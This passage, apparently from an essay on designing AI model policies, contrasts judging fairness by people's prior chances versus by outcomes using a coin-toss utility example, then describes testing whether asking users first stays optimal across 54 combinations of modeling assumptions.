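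Judging a policy by people's chances beforehand can lead to a different choice than judging it by the results. Suppose a coin toss gives one of two people a utility of 8 and the other 2, while a compromise gives each of them 4.5. Before the toss, each person's expected utility is 5, so the toss looks better. Afterwards, the product of their utilities is 16, compared with 20.25 under the compromise, so the compromise looks better. *When to Ask a Question* judges by results. An assistant that answers each user at random, in proportion to public opinion, looks fairer when judged by chances.

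The researchers can at least show how much the best policy depends on these decisions. Three definitions of the population, three scales, three levels of inequality aversion and two ways of judging give 54 combinations, and they can compute the best policy for each. If asking users first is best in all 54, the officials don't need to settle the philosophical disputes. If it is best in only 30, the officials have to choose, and they can use the model to see which residents would lose under each choice and by how much.
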